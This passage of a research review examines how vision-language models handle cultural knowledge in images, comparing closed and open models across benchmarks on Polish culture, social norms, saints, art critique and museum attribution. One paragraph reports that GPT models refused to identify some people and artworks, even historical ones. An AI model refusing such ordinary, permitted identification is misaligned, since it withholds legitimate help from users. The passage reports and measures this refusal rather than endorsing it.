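The total number of parameters can be a misleading guide to performance, because some newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It scored 60.0%, well below the 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters. The 397-billion-parameter version uses 17 billion per token and scored 74.7%, barely more than the 27-billion-parameter model.

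The closed-open gaps from GIMMICK, KRETA, CulturalVQA and Hanfu-Bench are therefore out of date. None of these studies tested a model from 2026, and nobody appears to have rerun GIMMICK, KRETA or Hanfu-Bench on newer models. The effect of size within a model family is less likely to have changed. Newer work also still compares closed and open models of mismatched size. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 and three other OpenAI models with open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

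### Scores of 2026 models

Some 2026 benchmarks include recent closed and open models. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) has 300 picture questions about Poland written by annotators, 100 each on history and culture, contemporary life, and geography. A program checked whether the free-text answers contained the required words. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of pictures that differ in one socially meaningful detail. For example, one picture shows a plate of three fish as a gift in Japan and the other shows a plate of four, and the Japanese word for "four" sounds like "death". The model had to label each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and scored only if it got both pictures in a pair right. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tests general knowledge about pictures and is included here for comparison.

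| Task | Closed model | Open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Chinese posts with pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 82.7% | Kimi-K3: 80.3% | 2.4 |
| Labelling both pictures of a pair | Gemini 3 Flash: 25.3% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 23.0% | 2.3 |
| General knowledge about pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57.1% | Qwen3.5-122B: 54.2% | 2.9 |
| Polish history and culture | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 82% | Qwen3.5-397B: 51% | 31 |
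| Polish contemporary life | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 83% | Qwen3.5-397B: 40% | 43 |
| Polish geography and environment | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 85% | Qwen3.5-397B: 51% | 34 |

The gap on picture pairs is small mostly because all the models did badly. In 63.7% of the pairs, one picture is meaningful and the other neutral. A model that never chose "offensive" and picked at random between the other two labels would get a quarter of these pairs right, or about 16% of the total. GPT-4o scored 16.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored a little higher than that, but was very poor at spotting offensive behaviour. On a measure that scores single pictures and gives the three labels equal weight, Gemini scored 55.8 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 44.2.

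The near-tie in translation is better evidence that an open model can keep up, but the 2.4-point difference on 498 posts could easily be chance. The judge model also passed about 44% of the translations that people had rated inadequate, along with 89% of the adequate ones. If it made these errors equally often for every model, a true difference between two models would shrink to 0.89 − 0.44 = 45% of its size, so Gemini's real lead could be about 5 points. Gemini also had an advantage because Li and colleagues used it to select posts that it translated better with the picture than without. Group averages hide the near-tie, with closed configurations at 81% and open ones at 67%, because the open group includes models with as few as 4 billion parameters.

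The Chinese posts may also suit the open models, since Kimi and Qwen come from Chinese developers, who have good reason to train on a lot of Chinese text. They have no such advantage on Polish questions, where the gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions per subject. Model size doesn't explain the gap well either, since Qwen3.5-397B has five times as many parameters as the largest open model in GIMMICK. It can also read Polish, passing 78% of the tests on transcribing difficult Polish documents, against 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most likely cause is that Google trained on more material about Poland, or lost less of it when filtering its data, but Google does not publish enough about its training to confirm this.

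Closed models also differ widely on Poland. GPT-5.5 averaged about 75% across the three subjects and Claude Fable 5 about 74%, but Grok 4.3 averaged only 50%, close to Qwen's 47%. The GPT models refused to identify some people and works of art, even historical ones, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so their scores probably understate their knowledge.

Open models have also caught up with some closed ones. Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's lightweight model from 2025, and somewhat better than GPT-4o. Kimi-K3 did better on geography, scoring 60%, but was still 25 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

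### Saints and less documented traditions

Closed general models have also beaten classifiers trained for a single cultural task. Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models*, had models identify the saint in paintings and other images of ten frequent figures, including the Virgin Mary. They compared the results with ResNet50, an older type of image classifier, trained on labelled examples from each of three collections. The table shows scores for models that received only the saints' names, without descriptions or examples:

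| Collection | Trained classifier | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best open dual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtDL | 84.4% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| ICONCLASS | 40.5% | 75.3% | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| Wikidata | 44.0% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 66.3% |

The ArtDL result is the most impressive because that collection has about 42,000 images and its classifier was a strong baseline. The other two classifiers were trained on only about 600 images each, so they were easier to beat. The study did not test open vision-language models that answer in text, so it provides little evidence about the gap between closed and open models.

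The Wikidata scores are odd because GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models scored between 45% and 46%, although they had been far apart on ICONCLASS, and an open dual encoder with about 400 million parameters scored 20 points higher. Spinaci and colleagues found 36 pairs of near-identical pictures across the collections, mostly one in ArtDL and one in Wikidata. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both pictures the same label in only 12 pairs. In one pair, it recognised Saint Peter in the ArtDL copy but called him John the Baptist in the other. They attribute this to differences in image size. A technical fault, such as matching answers to the wrong pictures, would also fit the pattern, so the Wikidata scores are weak evidence that these models know less about saints than their other scores suggest.

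Saints are an unusually favourable case for general models because painters gave them standard attributes, such as Peter's keys, which scholars have long catalogued. Spinaci and colleagues also think the closed models probably saw ArtDL and ICONCLASS in training. The GIMMICK scores for sub-Saharan Africa suggest that accuracy would be much lower for traditions with less written about them. A general model might still beat a specially trained classifier on such traditions, because a classifier with only a few hundred labelled pictures would also do badly.

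Extra training can bring an open model level with a closed one. Yerukola and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on about 64,000 generated pictures of social customs, with explanations. Its score on their picture pairs rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash. The largest gains, 15 to 25 points, were in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where models had done worst. Its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

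## Experiments that separate seeing from knowing

The nadaswaram is a long South Indian wind instrument with a flaring bell. Suppose a model sees a photograph of one, is asked where people play it at weddings, and gets the answer wrong. The model may not have recognised the instrument, or it may not know where people play it.

Researchers can tell failures of seeing from failures of knowing by asking the same question in a different form. If a model fails on a picture of a nadaswaram but answers correctly when the question names the instrument, it has the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture. Other experiments keep the question and change the picture, or remove the answer options. In a similar test, CulturalVQA replaced its pictures with labels from Google Lens.

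### Facts that models hold but cannot reach from a picture

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* tests models on named and pictured concepts with CulturalBind, a dataset of 3,216 images of 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other concepts from 14 regions. For each concept, the researchers asked models to describe it from its name, answer factual questions that named it, name it from a picture, and answer the same factual questions with the name replaced by a phrase such as "this wind instrument". A model graded the free-text answers.

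| Model | Describes the named concept | Facts, concept named | Names the pictured concept | Facts, concept pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 90.5% | 67.7% | 44.6% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 82.8% | 52.2% | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 77.4% | 47.1% | 36.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 56.2% | 32.4% | 34.6% | 23.9% |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine in ten concepts but named fewer than half of them from pictures. Its score on factual questions fell by 27.5 points when the questions showed a picture instead of giving the name. The drop may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, which eliminated its lucky guesses but not those of other models.

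Larger models improved much more at describing concepts than at naming them from pictures. Between the smaller and larger Qwen3-VL, the description score rose by 21 points and the naming score by less than 2. A larger language model can store more facts from text, but its image encoder is often about the same size as the smaller model's.

Knowing a concept in words helps a model recognise it in pictures, though far from reliably. The researchers argue that the two abilities are largely separate, because the correlation between them is weak and does not grow with model size. It is 0.18 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for a 4-billion-parameter InternVL model. But GPT-5.2 named 41% of the concepts it could describe and 19% of those it could not, a wider gap than the smaller model's 26% and 11%. GPT-5.2's correlation is lower because it could describe nearly every concept, which leaves few in the other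 group. With groups of equal size and the same 22-point gap, its correlation would be about 0.3.

The same researchers then tried to repair the failures by knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a trained model to correct one answer. They took pictures that three open models had misnamed and adjusted the last layer of each one's language model to produce the right name. All three then named the training picture correctly, and they named a different picture of the same concept 62% to 70% of the time. But they correctly answered only 14% to 17% of the factual questions about the pictured concept. Seven other editing methods did little better. In a sample of answers from before and after editing, the edits fixed 236 and broke 198, and most answers did not change.

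A model can therefore learn to label a picture "nadaswaram" without connecting the picture to facts it has already learned about the nadaswaram. The researchers suggest that a model may identify what a picture shows only in its later layers, after the layers that retrieve facts, but they did not test this directly.

### Pictures that give the answer away

*BLEnD-Vis* found the opposite, with pictures raising scores. Each fact about everyday life in its 16 regions appears in three four-option questions. The first names a region and asks, for example, which food people eat there. The second names the food and asks for the region. The third is the same as the second, but replaces the food's name with a picture and the words "this food". Across 12 models, scores averaged 54.0% on the first, 52.0% on the second and 69.8% on the third.

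The pictures helped least with the United States, which models already did well on:

| Region | Region named, asks for the thing | Thing named, asks for the region | Thing pictured, asks for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Greece | 54.4% | 48.4% | 74.6% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
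| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

When the question named an item without showing it, models probably chose well-documented places too often, which raises the score for the United States and lowers it for North Korea and Algeria. A picture can correct this because it also shows the item's surroundings. The prompt for each generated picture included the region, so an Algerian rice pudding may appear in an Algerian bowl on an Algerian table. Models scored about as well on a sample of real photographs as on the generated pictures, but real photographs have local surroundings too.

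The picture rarely misled GPT-4o, the strongest model, though the average across regions doesn't show this. GPT-4o got 63.4% right when the question named the thing, 92.0% right when it showed the thing, and 60.8% right both ways. The share right both ways could not have exceeded 63.4%, so the 60.8% is weak evidence for the researchers' view that models connect words and pictures poorly. Of the facts GPT-4o got right in words, it also got 96% right from the picture. It often failed to get from the name to the region, but it could usually identify the region from the picture.

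### Pictures that add mistakes

For *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had teams in eight Asian countries write 27,000 multiple-choice questions in ten languages. Each picture question also has a version in words with the same options. Models scored highest on text-only questions, lower on questions with pictures and lowest on spoken ones. The text-only set contains different questions from the picture set, so the ranking alone does not show that pictures caused the errors.

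The better evidence comes from questions that Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered correctly when they were put in words alone but incorrectly when it was given the picture. Often it did not understand the picture, and in other cases it focused on whatever the question mentioned and missed the decisive detail. One question was about the master of the person shown. That person is Erlang Shen, a Chinese god, and the clue is the celestial dog in the upper right corner. A map of which parts of the picture influenced the model's answer shows that it relied mostly on the human figure.

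Sometimes the model recognised the subject but still went wrong. It correctly identified a statue of Guan Yu, a general later worshipped as a god, then made several false statements while working towards an answer. The researchers took 50 questions on which the model had reasoned falsely when shown the picture but not when given the question in words. They had it write a short description of each picture, deleted the picture, and let it continue from the description. It then answered 19 of the 50 correctly.

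This suggests that the picture itself can disturb the reasoning that follows recognition. But Zheng and colleagues chose 50 questions that the model had got wrong, and it might have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt with the picture. A rerun with the picture would have shown how many of the 19 corrections came from removing it.

Correct answers can also hide mistakes. Zheng and colleagues asked models to explain their choices and had a model judge compare each explanation with the facts the question writers considered necessary. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, 5% to 20% of correct answers came with an explanation that contradicted or omitted those facts. The rate was higher for several open models.

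Another experiment broke down multi-step questions that two models had failed into three to eight simpler ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got at least one of the simpler questions wrong in 62% of cases, and the open model Qwen3-30B in 71%, so missing knowledge was the more common cause of failure. In 35% of cases, Claude answered all the simpler questions and then the original one correctly, which means it had the facts but had not combined them unaided.

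### Why pictures help in one study and hurt in another

The results conflict mainly because the text versions provide different information. In CulturalBind, the text version names the concept and the picture version omits the name, so a model that can't recognise a nadaswaram has to answer a question about an unknown instrument. The text version in MMA-ASIA also states what the viewer would otherwise have to recognise.

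In BLEnD-Vis the name helps much less. People in many regions eat rice pudding, so the name gives little information about where this one comes from, while the dish and the table may give a lot. The question also asks for the region, which is the kind of thing a background reveals. The background would have helped less if the question had been on which holiday people eat the pudding.

A picture therefore helps when it contains evidence that the words leave out, but hurts when it replaces a name that the model needs. Neither type of study shows in general whether models know more in words or in pictures. CulturalBind is more relevant to questions like those in Hanfu-Bench, where the viewer has to identify a feature and then use knowledge about it.

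### Recognition and reasoning on the same photograph

Hsieh, Liu and colleagues, in *TaiwanVQA*, paired each of 1,000 photographs from Taiwan with a question about what it shows and a question that requires some reasoning. All 12 models did better on recognition. Hsieh and colleagues then sorted the reasoning questions by whether the answer follows from the picture alone, requires knowledge of Taiwan, or depends on a complicated scene. The first two groups make up 92% of them:

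| Model | Recognition | Reasoning from the picture alone | Reasoning with knowledge of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 93.4% | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 87.3% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| InternVL3-78B (open) | 86.5% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 84.6% | 67.8% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o scored 19 points lower on reasoning questions that need no outside knowledge than on recognition questions, and its score did not fall further when questions required knowledge of Taiwan. Its weakness was therefore probably in reasoning about pictures generally. For InternVL3-78B, about half of the drop appeared only when questions required knowledge of Taiwan. However, the recognition and reasoning questions are about different facts, so some of the gap may be due to the reasoning questions being harder.

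The recognition scores also partly reflect the ability to read Chinese. About a third of the recognition questions involve Chinese text in the photograph, such as a shop sign. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 89.5% of these right and 66.0% of the others.

Hsieh and colleagues asked every multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right all four times. Someone who picks a random letter each time would succeed on 0.4% of questions, but someone who picks the most plausible-sounding option and sticks to it would still score about 25%. This explains why GPT-4o scored 24.6% on recognition and 30.8% on reasoning without any picture. Although these scores are far above 0.4%, they show little or no knowledge.

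Removing the options lowered GPT-4o's scores by about 10 points on both recognition and reasoning questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.4% to 79.5% on recognition and from 85.3% to 64.3% on reasoning. A list of options makes recognition easier, since a model may match a picture to a name it would not have produced by itself. Another model graded the open answers, which adds some error. The open format required only one correct answer instead of four, so the true effect of removing the options may be larger than these drops.

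### Foreign flags and familiar fires

Models can also answer correctly without recognising the object, by relying on something next to it. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues tested this in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* with pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They added another country's flag, a landmark from that country, or both. One method pasted a small flag into the top right corner, and the other used an image generator to blend it into the scene. The models had to name the object and the country it originally comes from.

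All 14 model configurations became less accurate, by 8.4% on average with pasted images and 17.3% with blended ones. A pasted flag lowered accuracy by up to 18.4% and a pasted landmark by up to 6.9%. Accuracy fell more for identifying the country than for naming the object, and when less accurate models were wrong, they more often answered with the flag's country. In one example, Gemini first linked a garment's wide sleeves and embroidery to West or Central Africa, then chose the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of that country's flag.

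The pasted flags are the cleaner test because they leave the object unchanged, so the flag must have caused the additional errors. An image generator may also alter the dish or the garment, and the researchers checked only 130 of the blended pictures, which they rated 4.49 out of 5 on average.

A flag can be a reasonable clue because flags often hang near things from the same country. A person who doesn't recognise a dish would probably use one too, but a person who knows the dish well would ignore it. Similarly, Hanfu-Bench found that backgrounds raised accuracy on some features, and those backgrounds usually pointed to the right answer.

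Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, looked at a single cue, fire. They showed nine models 77 pictures of Western festivals, non-Western festivals and emergencies such as wildfires, and asked each model to identify "the cultural event or tradition". GPT-4o recognised every picture of Burning Man, an American desert festival, but none of Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China. Qwen2.5-VL-72B mislabelled three of the ten emergencies, including a wildfire that it called Guy Fawkes Night.

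The prompt encourages that mistake by assuming that the picture shows a tradition, and Yu and colleagues chose it as a stress test. The evidence for a gap between Western and non-Western festivals is weak because there are only a few pictures of each festival. GPT-4o's 42.9% on Inti Raymi, a Peruvian festival, is probably three pictures out of seven. The models also did very badly on Samhuinn, a Scottish festival, which suggests that fame matters more than whether a festival is Western. The paper includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie, but its tables give the model 0% on that festival, so either the example or the tables must be wrong.

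Yu and colleagues did not ask the models about the festivals in words, so the test cannot show whether a model failed to recognise a festival or did not know about it. GPT-4o may know a lot about Huobajie and fail only to recognise it in images.

### Dating Indian artefacts

*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* tests whether models place Indian artefacts in the right era. It has 600 questions of six types. Chance levels differ widely between them, so the last column uses the measure from the first section, the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The scores are those of GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models:

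| Task | Chance | GPT-5.2 | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which materials did not exist yet? | 6.25% | 92.1% | 92% |
| Which period is it from? | 25% | 65.0% | 53% |
| Which techniques existed? | 6.25% | 56.0% | 53% |
| Which of four is from another period? | 25% | 57.1% | 43% |
| Which three of five are from the same period? | 10% | 45.2% | 39% |
| Put four in chronological order | 4.2% | 37.2% | 34% |

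The question about materials is easy partly because the wrong answers can include modern materials such as plastic. A model that notices only that a pot is old can rule out plastic without knowing whether the pot is Bronze Age or medieval. Models also used wear as a sign of age. GPT-5.2 ranked a weathered Classical sculpture as older than a well-preserved Bronze Age seal, although the seal is at least two thousand years older.

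The researchers read 96 wrong answers from GPT-4o, 16 per task, and sorted them by cause. They attribute 29% to missing knowledge, 8% to misreading the picture and 63% to failures in comparing artefacts that the model had recognised correctly. Their breakdown by task, however, adds up to about 48%, 12.5% and 40% for the same causes. Misreading the picture is a minor cause in both sets of figures, but it is unclear whether missing knowledge or failed comparison is the most common.

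The label "comparison" is also doubtful. The researchers applied it to all 16 errors in chronological ordering, but dating errors probably caused many of them. When GPT-4o had to date a single artefact, it chose the right one of four periods 60% of the time. If it were equally accurate on each of four artefacts, it would date all four correctly only 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time, though it could still get the order right with some dates wrong.

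Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the type of object and its main material along with the picture raised its score on 120 questions only from 40.1% to 40.8%. The label "terracotta figure" doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned what distinguishes terracotta from different periods.

### Questions that leave the object unnamed

People who ask about a photograph often do not know the name of what it shows. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 picture questions from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photograph of a ceiling fitting. A language model rewrote each question to add the missing context, including things visible in the picture, and three people checked the result.

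The rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original question raised its score to 55.6%. Searching for "this" is of little use, so the model has to identify the object first. Some of the improvement may come from the rewriting itself, because the language model that did it could search the web for names and may have done part of the identification.

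Rewriting the questions did not fix gaps in cultural knowledge. A model that classified the remaining errors attributed 19.0% of them to missing knowledge of Korea, compared with 12.7% for the original questions. In a small English version of the test, the share was 2.7%. One picture shows orange sandbags beside a rural road. The sandbags are for use on snow, but models mistook them for road safety markers or wasp traps.

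None of these experiments can separate seeing from knowing for the sandbags, because recognising them means knowing what they are for. No rewording of the question could get around this, since calling them "sandbags for snow" would give away the answer and calling them "orange bags" would add nothing to the picture.

### Equal scores from different errors

None of the eight studies includes human scores on the same questions in its main results. People instead wrote or checked questions, rated pictures and confirmed that the automatic grading was sound. Yu and colleagues left out a human baseline because recognising such festivals takes specialised knowledge. Choi and colleagues' claim that every Korean driver would have known the sandbags is plausible, but they did not test any drivers.

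There is good evidence that models often fail to recognise things they know about, but no measurement of how often people do. This matters for any claim that a model has reached the level of a non-expert. In an invented test on historical dress with four options per question, a non-expert sees the relevant details in 95% of the pictures but knows what they mean only 42% of the time, while a model sees them in 50% of the pictures and knows what they mean 80% of the time. If seeing and knowing are independent, and the non-expert and the model both guess whenever either is missing, each gets about 40% of the questions right through knowledge and another 15% by guessing, for a score of 55%.

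The model and the non-expert would need different help. With a written description of the collar and sleeves, the model would score 85% and the non-expert about 57%. A guide to the dynasties would help the non-expert a great deal, but the model would still misread half of the robes.

GPT-4o and the non-experts scored nearly the same on Hanfu-Bench's multi-image questions, but they may have missed different ones. Comparing their individual answers could show whether they did. Testing both on a version of the questions that describes the visual features in words could show which of the two had trouble seeing those features.

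## Expert judgement of open-ended interpretation

A multiple-choice question can test whether a viewer recognises plum blossom in a Chinese ink painting or knows that it stands for resilience, but not whether the viewer would have thought to mention the symbol or could explain how the brushwork supports it. A curator writing about the painting has to do both without a list of options.

Researchers test interpretation by having models write about a picture and using expert judgement as the standard. Sometimes experts grade the text directly. In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025), experts judged how three models interpreted the emotions in 38 artworks. The models' texts showed a good knowledge of art history, but they relied on the conventional meanings of objects and styles and failed where an artist used these in a new or ambivalent way. Grading by hand is slow, so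 larger studies usually have experts write reference texts, which a keyword program or a model judge compares with the models' texts. The results of these studies depend on how closely the program or judge agrees with experts.

### Critiques at five levels

*VULCA-Bench* pairs 7,410 pictures of artworks with critiques by specialists. Western and Chinese art make up 82% of the pairs. The other six groups are Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian art, Buddhist murals, and works from the Hermitage museum. Each critique covers five levels, adapted from Panofsky's scheme:

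- L1, visual perception, such as colour and composition
- L2, technical analysis, such as materials and brush technique
- L3, cultural symbolism
- L4, historical context, such as the period and the artist's school
- L5, philosophical aesthetics, such as *qiyun* ("spirit resonance") in Chinese painting theory

For each tradition, the researchers listed 25 to 30 topics that a critique might discuss, and a critique had to cover at least 70% of them.

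Twelve specialists wrote the critiques and six others reviewed them, all with at least ten years of experience in their field. The two specialists in Western art were responsible for more than 4,200 critiques, including those of the Hermitage works. At an hour per critique, that would be about a year of full-time work for each of them, so they probably had little time to research individual works.

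In a pilot test, five models wrote critiques of 336 works, 48 from each of seven traditions. A program searched each critique for keywords and counted how many of the listed topics it mentioned:

| Model | Topics covered, L1–L2 | Topics covered, L3–L5 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 58.1% | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 46.8% | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 85.6% | 54.3% | 31.3 |
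| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3% | 48.2% | 36.1 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 78.4% | 40.7% | 37.7 |

Part of this drop also occurs in the specialists' own critiques, which cover at least 93% of the topics on the lower two levels and 70% to 89% on the upper three. Even the best model falls at least 12 points short of the specialists on the upper levels. But the two were measured differently, because the specialists ticked off the topics they had covered and the models were scored by keywords.

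A critique gets credit for a keyword even if it doesn't connect the keyword to the image. GPT-4o twice used the term *qiyun shengdong* ("spirit resonance and vitality") in its critique of a Song dynasty landscape without pointing to anything in the painting. In correcting the critique, the expert cited the layered mist, the varied brushstrokes and the use of empty space.

When the researchers put three expert critiques in the prompt as examples, the share of topics covered fell from 99.8% to 84.3% for GPT-4o and from 98.5% to 57.8% for DeepSeek-VL2, an open model. They suggest that the long prompt distracted the models or made them copy the format. But the models may also have followed the experts in being selective, and a lower keyword count could mean either a more selective critique or a worse one.

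GPT-4o's 99.8% is also far above its 65.3% average in the pilot. The researchers attribute this to the experiment using only Chinese and Western art, for which their keyword lists are most complete. If that is right, differences between traditions on this measure partly reflect the length of the lists.

### A judge calibrated to human ratings

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, added a model as a judge. Fifteen models wrote critiques of 294 works from six traditions. The researchers gave the models each work's title, artist and culture and told them to cover all five levels. The models therefore did not have to recognise the work, and could write at length about a famous painting using text in their training data.

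Claude Opus 4.5 compared each critique with the specialist's and rated five qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers then adjusted the average rating *S* to bring it closer to human ratings:

S* = 1 + 4σ(aS + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the constants *a* and *b* to fit 295 critiques that human experts had rated on the same scale.

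The adjustment made almost no difference. On 155 other critiques, the average distance between the judge's rating and the human one fell from 0.454 points to 0.446. The formula can stretch or shift the scale but can't change which critique ranks higher, so the correlation between the judge's and human rankings stayed at about 0.45. At that correlation, predicting a human rating from the judge's rating gives a typical error only about 11% smaller than assigning every critique the average score.

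By comparison, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of how well model judges correlate with experts and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low correlations were mostly for open-ended text.

The judge also has no clear advantage over counting keywords. The keyword count had a correlation of 0.53 with the human ratings on all 450 rated critiques. The judge's correlation is of a different type and comes from a smaller sample, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that the judge is more reliable.

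The judge's scores are more useful for comparing models than for assessing a single critique, because random errors largely cancel out over 294 works. A consistent preference for a certain kind of text does not cancel out. These are the scores for five of the models, with the average for all 15 calculated from the published table:

| Model | Coverage | Cultural alignment | Depth | Accuracy | Writing quality | Adjusted total |
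|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.49 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.55 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 4.49 | 4.10 | 4.41 | 3.33 | 4.51 | 4.21 |
| GPT-5 | 4.23 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.08 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 4.10 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (open) | 3.50 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.72 | 3.78 | 3.01 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.02 | 3.44 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 4.14 | 3.74 |

Yu, Wen and colleagues conclude that understanding declines from description to interpretation. Depth and alignment, which concern the upper three levels, score lower on average than coverage, which concerns all five levels. But the two best models score only about 0.1 points lower on depth than on coverage, and accuracy is their weakest quality. Qwen3-VL-235B came second overall but ninth for accuracy. Because the total averages five qualities, breadth and good prose can make up for wrong facts, which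 a museum would be unlikely to accept.

### Western and Chinese art

Critiques of Chinese art scored 0.39 points lower on average than critiques of Western art, and 13 of the 15 models did worse on Chinese art. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 1.08 points, while GPT-5.2 did very slightly better on Chinese art. The gap was about the same when the researchers compared only landscape paintings, so differences in subject matter do not explain it.

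To check the judge for bias, the researchers removed the culture label from its instructions for 50 critiques by GPT-4o. The gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61 points, which they take to rule out bias. But a critique that discusses Ming brushwork makes the culture obvious without a label, so removing the label did not hide which critiques were about Chinese art.

The reference texts may also set different standards, since different specialists wrote them and the Chinese list has 30 topics while the Western list has 25. A model could therefore score lower on Chinese art because the judge compared its critique with a more demanding text. The experts' own ratings of Chinese and Western critiques could help settle this, but the published gap is based on the judge's scores. The adjustment also made the judge's scores fit the human ratings about 6% worse for Islamic and Indian art, so comparisons involving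 those traditions are even less reliable.

### Personas and a knowledge base

In an earlier study, *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and Yi (2025) collected 163 commentaries by nine art historians on a single series of paintings, the *Twelve Months*, which Giuseppe Castiglione painted for the Qing court. A text classifier scored each commentary from 0 to 1 on each of 38 labels, such as "Symbolism" and "Profound Insight". The researchers then had four models write commentaries, with and without help, and scored them in the same way. The help was a knowledge base about the subject and a persona to adopt, such as the Victorian critic John Ruskin, the Song dynasty poet Su Shi or a character called Mama Zola.

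Qwen2.5-VL improved on several labels, including profound insight (from 0.31 to 0.61) and strong argumentation (from 0.33 to 0.66). With the Mama Zola persona and the knowledge base, it scored 9.2 out of 10 overall, the same as the art historians' average.

This is very weak evidence that a model with 7 billion parameters writes like an art historian. The classifier reads only the text, so it can't tell whether a commentary fits the painting. One of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, can't process pictures, yet its scores were similar to the others'. The art historians scored only 0.093 for clear logic, which is more likely a fault of the classifier than of their reasoning. They scored 0.199 for brushwork, compared with 0.937 for the unaided Qwen model, probably because the model discussed technique in general terms while the historians concentrated on history and symbolism.

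The personas and the knowledge base probably changed how the models wrote. The five best configurations all used both, so their ranking cannot show which helped more. A knowledge base could supply facts that a model lacks, while a persona mostly affects the model's tone and which topics it discusses.

### Attributing museum objects

Judging is easier when the expert text consists of facts. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. The models had to fill in five fields of the catalogue record: title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. A model judge compared the answers with the curators' records.

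The researchers first checked the judge. Two people independently marked 675 outputs, a third settled their disagreements, and four candidate judges marked the same outputs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best candidate judge, a DeepSeek model, had an agreement score of 0.787 with the settled human marks. The two human markers had a score of 0.767 with each other, so the judge was about as reliable as a single human marker.

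The models got 36% to 50% of the fields right, but all five fields right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. The title is a strict requirement, since "Standing Female Figure" does not count for a statue catalogued as a Muse. Without the title, the models got all four remaining fields right for 7% to 17% of objects. Their answers were often partly right. One model correctly named Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a dish but described the dish as European.

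Models most often confused an object's style with where it was made. GPT-4.1-mini identified an American butter pat, a small porcelain dish from 1885, as French, while Qwen-VL-Max identified it as Japanese and Pixtral as Chinese. In contrast to the critique study, models did best on East Asian objects, and no region was consistently the hardest. It may be easy for a model to identify a scroll as Chinese but hard for it to write about the scroll as well as a Chinese art historian.

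These scores don't measure how far models are behind curators, because no curator attributed the objects from photographs. The catalogue records draw on archives, inscriptions and examination of the objects, and a specialist who saw only a photograph of the butter pat might well call it European too. The catalogue provides the correct answers, but an expert baseline would require curators to work from the same photographs.

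The judge agrees well with people, but that also does not make it reliable for ranking models with similar scores. On 584 outputs with complete human marks, people found all five fields correct in 4.3% of cases and the judge in 4.6%. Yet the correlation between the human and automatic rankings of the nine models was only 0.28, because a difference of one or two objects can move a model several places.

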